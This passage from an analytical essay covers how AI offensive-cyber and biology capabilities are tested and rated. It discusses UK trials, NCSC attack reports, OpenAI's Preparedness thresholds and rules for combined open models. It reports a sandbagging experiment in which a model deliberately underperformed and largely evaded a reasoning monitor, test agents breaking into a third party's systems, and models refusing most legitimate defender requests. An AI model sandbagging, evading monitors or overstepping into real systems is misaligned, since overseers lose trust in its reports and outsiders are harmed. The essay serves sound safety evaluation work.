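Tests on real systems avoid the problem of artificial targets. In June 2026, British government departments reported that they had used frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. They found more than 400, and the government has patched hundreds, according to *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026). By December, the UK was reporting a total of more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, according to *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (iTnews, 2026). That is about 70 per department.

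The trial confirms that people using current models can find weaknesses in systems that matter, because no test designer planted these flaws. Software companies have had a similar experience. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, pointed to technology providers that now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and to the Linux project, which had patched more than a thousand in a month.

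But finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, so the trial is more like a very large component test on real targets than like Zero Energy. The total of 1,300 doesn't show how many of the flaws an outsider could have reached or how many would have been useful in an attack. Jiang and colleagues found that vulnerabilities an agent can exploit one by one may still not form a working chain. The total also doesn't show what the same staff would have found in the same time with ordinary tools, which is needed to measure uplift.

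The departments were also working on their own systems with permission. An attacker must avoid detection and may know much less about the target, but can choose the weakest of 18 departments and needs only one way in. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much repair work is needed than of how often an AI system's attacks would succeed.

### Attacks that have already happened

The NCSC's account of real attacks comes closest to the harm that ranges are supposed to predict. On 24 November 2026, the agency warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) about attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are harnesses built for authorised security testing that criminals have since adopted. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations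 in several sectors. Attackers were combining the frameworks with cheap open models or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

This confirms that assembled systems are now doing harm outside the laboratory. It also supports including some features that made earlier ranges look artificial. The NCSC says that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The attacks did change in speed, scale, persistence and cost. Victims with familiar weaknesses and slow defences have much in common with the company in The Last Ones, a range that even an open-weight model, Kimi K3, has completed. In most of the summer's testing accidents, too, the models got into real systems by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. A weakly defended range may therefore be a fairly good model of the organisations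 that attackers actually reach, though a poor one of a bank.

The NCSC's account can't confirm the success rates that testers measure in ranges. A range measures only one factor in Murray and colleagues' risk models, the chance that an attempt succeeds, while an agency that collects incident reports sees the combined result of all the factors. If AI made attempts ten times cheaper and attackers made ten times as many, successful attacks would rise tenfold even if the AI were no better at hacking than the people it replaced. The NCSC's emphasis on cost and persistence suggests that part of the rise comes from cheaper, more numerous attempts.

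Incident reports are also incomplete. Organisations can report only the attacks they notice, and they may not be able to tell whether the attacker used AI. The most skilful intruders are the least likely to be noticed, so the reports will tend to make AI-assisted attacks look clumsier than they are.

Reports of real attacks also arrive late. In September, Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in software patches. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still seen no increase in exploitation to match the vulnerabilities that companies were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September. The statements may not conflict, because attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses rather than newly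 discovered ones. But anyone who had taken the lack of a visible rise in early November as proof that results from the ranges overstated the threat would have had to reconsider within the month.

The same caution applies to Zero Energy. The NCSC's account includes no comparable attack on a well-defended company and says attackers are using nothing new, while AISI describes models doing original research. Both can be true, because AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on the range from 10 to 13 November with its safeguards off, and OpenAI released the model later that month with them on. Attackers who rely on cheap open models don't yet have anything known to match it, and they have little reason to look for new weaknesses while old ones still work. The NCSC acted on the result without waiting for a comparable real attack. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026)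 told organisations that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus" for all of them.

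## Which kind of test should decide whether a danger threshold is crossed?

The NCSC could act on a simulated attack because issuing a warning has few downsides. But an AI developer that decides a model has crossed a capability threshold may have to delay the release, restrict who can use the model and pay for constant monitoring. OpenAI faced this decision over cybersecurity in 2026, and its published documents give a fairly full record of the evidence it used.

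### Two routes to a Critical rating

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical under its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that family of models, defines these levels for cybersecurity. A model can reach either level in two ways.

| Level | By exploiting flaws | By carrying out whole attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations | Automates complete operations against reasonably hardened targets |
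| Critical | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, without human help | Devises and executes new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal |

The exploit criterion is closer to a component skill, and the whole-attack criterion is closer to an end-to-end task. The division isn't exact, because building a working exploit for a modern browser can itself take days and many linked steps. A test of that work covers the exploit from start to finish but only one component of the intrusion.

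Either criterion is enough, so OpenAI can rate a model as Critical without seeing it take over a network. Ruling out the rating is harder, because OpenAI needs evidence that the model meets neither criterion.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at High

In July 2026, OpenAI used two sets of component tests to check whether GPT-5.6 Sol reached the High threshold. The first had 63 capture-the-flag tasks, chosen because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them. Sol scored 96.7%. In the second, CVE-Bench, a model must attack web applications without their source code or a description of the flaw.

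For the Critical level, OpenAI used a much more open-ended test called VulnLMP. The model had to look for unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers, and turn them into working attacks. Its harness could pursue many lines of investigation at once over several days. Sol found credible flaws and got part of the way to exploiting some of them, but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI thought Sol's main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work and how to develop them. It treated the result as evidence for a High rating and against a Critical one.

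AISI's tests of the same model show how much the choice of evidence matters. Sol scored 95% on expert-level puzzles and completed The Last Ones, a weakly defended range, in 7 of 10 attempts. Success on that range doesn't clearly meet even the High criterion for whole attacks. On another range, Doing Life, which has antivirus software on every machine, Sol reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished. If OpenAI had required a complete attack against a reasonably hardened network, it might not have rated Sol as High.

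OpenAI also ruled out Critical capability for Terra and Luna, the smaller models in the family, without reporting separate VulnLMP results for them. It reasoned that Sol had failed to build a complete exploit and that Terra and Luna scored lower than Sol on tests such as the capture-the-flag tasks, so they would also fall short of Critical. This use of component scores is sensible because the scores only have to rank related models. Comparing models from different companies this way would be riskier, since GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks but got less far on The Last Ones.

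### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, from a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion. The announcement's wording sets a low bar for action, because it means only that the evidence against Critical capability was no longer good enough, not that Astra had met either criterion.

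The company began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and could interrupt risky activity. It also protected the model's weights more strongly, restricted network access and planned tests with government agencies.

On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The tests behind the rating, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), were quite different from those in July. OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench because they were saturated, and replaced VulnLMP with other automated tests and expert assessments.

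Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated benchmark, even with the least reasoning effort OpenAI tried. This was less impressive than it looked, because the benchmark uses known vulnerabilities, some of which were probably in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. On another new test, of 22 targets resembling parts of OpenAI's own systems, Astra succeeded on ten and Sol on one.

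The expert assessments came closest to the exploit criterion. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra broke the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control in no more than 12 hours.

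In this test, Astra worked through OpenAI's Codex harness with web access and up to 64 subagents, so its rating partly reflects the performance of the whole system, not just the model. Irregular tested Astra without internet access and saw no success against fully hardened targets. The difference in tools may explain part of the difference in results, although the targets also differed.

None of the tests in the card is an attack on a whole hardened network, so the rating seems to rest on the exploit criterion. OpenAI's summary of what Critical means for Astra also closely follows that criterion. OpenAI still had to generalise, because the criterion requires working exploits in "many" critical systems and the expert assessments covered two. Irregular's results on other real products make the generalisation more reasonable, but a strict reader could have asked for more evidence.

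Evidence about whole attacks came later, when AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December. By then, OpenAI had been taking extra precautions for nearly four months, and the model had been on the market for 89 days.

On 22 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, as High but not Critical. Eight weeks later, it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which separates the tests that informed the Critical assessment from those included only for information. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A developer that waits for conclusive proof about its best model may therefore have only a couple of months before it faces the same question about a cheaper one.

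### How OpenAI sets the biology thresholds

OpenAI relies far more on component tests in biology. A model counts as High if it can give meaningful help to novices trying to create a known severe threat. OpenAI thinks a lack of practical laboratory knowledge is one of the main things holding novices back, so it tests models with four sets of questions about it. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results. OpenAI usually sets the pass mark at the score of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts.

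| Questions about | Pass mark | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as passed, but without the adjustment for refusals Astra would have passed only two. The adjustment is deliberately cautious, because a model that refuses a question may know the answer, and someone who gets round its safeguards could obtain it. But the adjustment can also pass a model that lacks the knowledge, since it might have answered some of the refused questions wrongly. OpenAI suspects that two of the four tests are saturated and may retire them.

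OpenAI describes the High rating as a precaution that further laboratory studies could overturn, which is fair given how inconclusive the Active Site trial was. Component scores trigger safeguards that the slower end-to-end evidence may later show were unnecessary. If OpenAI had waited for a trial to show clear uplift, biology models might still have no special safeguards.

OpenAI rates a model Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI tests for this indirectly, using four harmless prediction tasks based mostly on unpublished laboratory results. In one, the model predicts how changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 on this task, where 1 is perfect prediction and the pass mark is 0.60. It also fell short on the other three, so OpenAI ruled out a Critical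 rating.

This applies the missing-step argument to biology. OpenAI used similar reasoning in July to justify the pass mark for an earlier protein test, noting that errors compound from one step to the next. The argument's weak point is the pass mark, because nobody has shown that a project becomes feasible at 0.60 and not at 0.50. OpenAI set the marks for its three newest tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it says that choosing the marks was difficult.

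OpenAI ruled out Critical capability for GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity mainly because the model failed a long, open-ended test, but ruled it out in biology because models failed short ones. The tests differed partly because a failed attempt to break into a browser is harmless, whereas nobody should try to make a dangerous new pathogen to find out whether a model can help.

### The defence of early warning

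People who want component scores to trigger precautions can cite OpenAI's experience in August 2026. The company needed weeks to strengthen and test its safeguards. If it had waited until Astra completed an attack on a realistic network, it would have been doing that work after the danger was established, with a highly capable model in use inside the company.

Anyone who waits also assumes that the first complete attack will happen in a test. Before the August announcement, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of short exploit tasks, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but the agents were running in a test without them.

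The argument doesn't require component scores to be accurate forecasts. Suppose that a precaution costs C, that a missed danger would cost L, and that the precaution would prevent the harm. If p is the probability that the model really is dangerous, the precaution is worth taking when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the harm would be 50 times as bad as the burden of the precaution, a developer should take the precaution once the probability of harm passes 2%. Most alarms at that threshold will be false, but that doesn't justify ignoring them. "Cannot rule out" is a reasonable standard for this kind of decision.

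False alarms still do harm, and some of it falls on defenders. OpenAI tested how often its models complete legitimate security tasks with the normal safeguards on. When asked to write a demonstration exploit so that a defender could confirm a flaw, Astra complied 2.4% of the time, compared with 92% for users in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. But Sol, which is only rated High, complied just 5% of the time with the normal safeguards. On this task, at least, defenders had already lost most of the help before OpenAI rated any model as Critical. The added burden of the higher rating comes more from delay and monitoring. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use takes significant computing power.

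Saturation is a more serious objection. By July, OpenAI had rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in both cybersecurity and biology, the first time it had given its smaller models that rating. If every new model crosses the threshold, a developer can no longer use it to tell which one needs more attention.

### The defence of waiting for proof

Supporters of end-to-end proof can answer that the threshold describes what a model can do, so the evidence should show the model doing it. A high score on ExploitBench could come from memory, as OpenAI found. Memory is a much less plausible explanation for a working attack on an up-to-date browser. A company that restricts its product for months also owes its customers a better reason than a pass mark based on a survey.

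Requiring proof of a complete attack also limits the developer's freedom to choose its own answer. OpenAI writes the criteria, selects the tests, sets the pass marks and decides when to retire a test. It cleared Sol in July using VulnLMP and rated Astra as Critical in September using other tests. It had good reasons for the change, and the Critical rating doesn't suggest that it was trying to avoid restrictions. But a less careful company could replace a test that its model was about to pass. It would have more trouble disputing a complete attack that outside testers had watched.

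This defence works well for confirming danger but badly for ruling it out. OpenAI, like AISI, treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model might also fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch deliberate failure reliably.

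Astra was following instructions in that experiment, so the result doesn't show that it underperforms without being told to. But the result does make low scores weaker evidence of low ability, whether they come from puzzles or ranges. Mowshowitz raises this worry about the biology results for GPT-6.2, which showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. He doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident.

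I think neither kind of test should decide alone, because a developer's decisions don't all need the same evidence. Isolating a model and monitoring its use are fairly easy to do and to reverse, so a worrying component score should be enough to start them. Keeping a useful model from defenders for a year has serious downsides and should require something closer to a demonstration of the danger, unless the harm would be so severe that even a small probability justifies it. Lifting precautions should be harder than imposing them, so if a model fails a range test, its high component scores should still count until testers know why it failed.

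### Several open models and no single developer

All of this assumes that one company trained the model, tested it and controls access to it. Suppose instead that someone downloads three open-weight models from three developers and joins them with a free harness, so that one plans, one writes code and one checks the results. Combining models can add capability that none of them has alone, so the assembled system might be above the threshold even if each developer tested its own model honestly and found it below.

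OpenAI's threat model already covers part of this problem by including users who combine individually harmless steps across accounts, products and tools. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, not open-weight models running on other people's computers.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest towards requiring tests of a model inside a system. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter covers developers of the most capable models, not people who build systems from them. Under the code, those developers should consider the software that others might foreseeably build a model into, and the computing power available when it runs. Their tests should also draw out the model's full abilities, for example with harnesses and tools. The code's examples of suitable tests include question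 sets, benchmarks, simulations and studies of human uplift, but it has no rule for which should prevail if their results conflict.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the choice of test to the developer. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require the developer to test a model with tools or inside a system. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not contribute materially. Harm from an assembled system could therefore still count, but the definition would be awkward to apply to three models that each supplied a third of the work.

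New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was more specific than California's SB 53. It required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, giving it more computing power or combining it with other software. Later amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53 and centred it on a published framework.

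Neither the two state laws nor the AI Act makes the person who joined the models responsible for testing the result for dangerous capabilities. The state laws place their main duties on large companies that have trained a frontier model, so those duties don't fall on someone who has only joined existing models. Under the AI Act, a business that sells the assembled system becomes the provider of an AI system, but its duties depend mainly on what the system is for, such as recruitment or credit scoring, rather than on how well it could attack a network. Someone who heavily retrains a model can become responsible for it as a model provider, but connecting unmodified models doesn't have that effect.

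Requiring whoever assembles such a system to test it would be useful for companies that sell these systems openly, but a criminal would ignore the requirement. The tests therefore have to happen before the models are released. A developer about to release an open-weight model could test it with a strong public harness and alongside the best open models available, choosing partners that solve tasks its own model fails. It can't test with partners that don't exist yet, so the developer that releases last can test the most combinations and has the best reason to do so. Early warning also matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release.

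If a better harness appears a year after testing and makes three old models more capable together, even a careful developer would miss the change. Government bodies such as AISI and CAISI are the most obvious candidates to repeat the tests then, since they can test models they didn't build. They could warn defenders about a dangerous combination but couldn't withdraw it.
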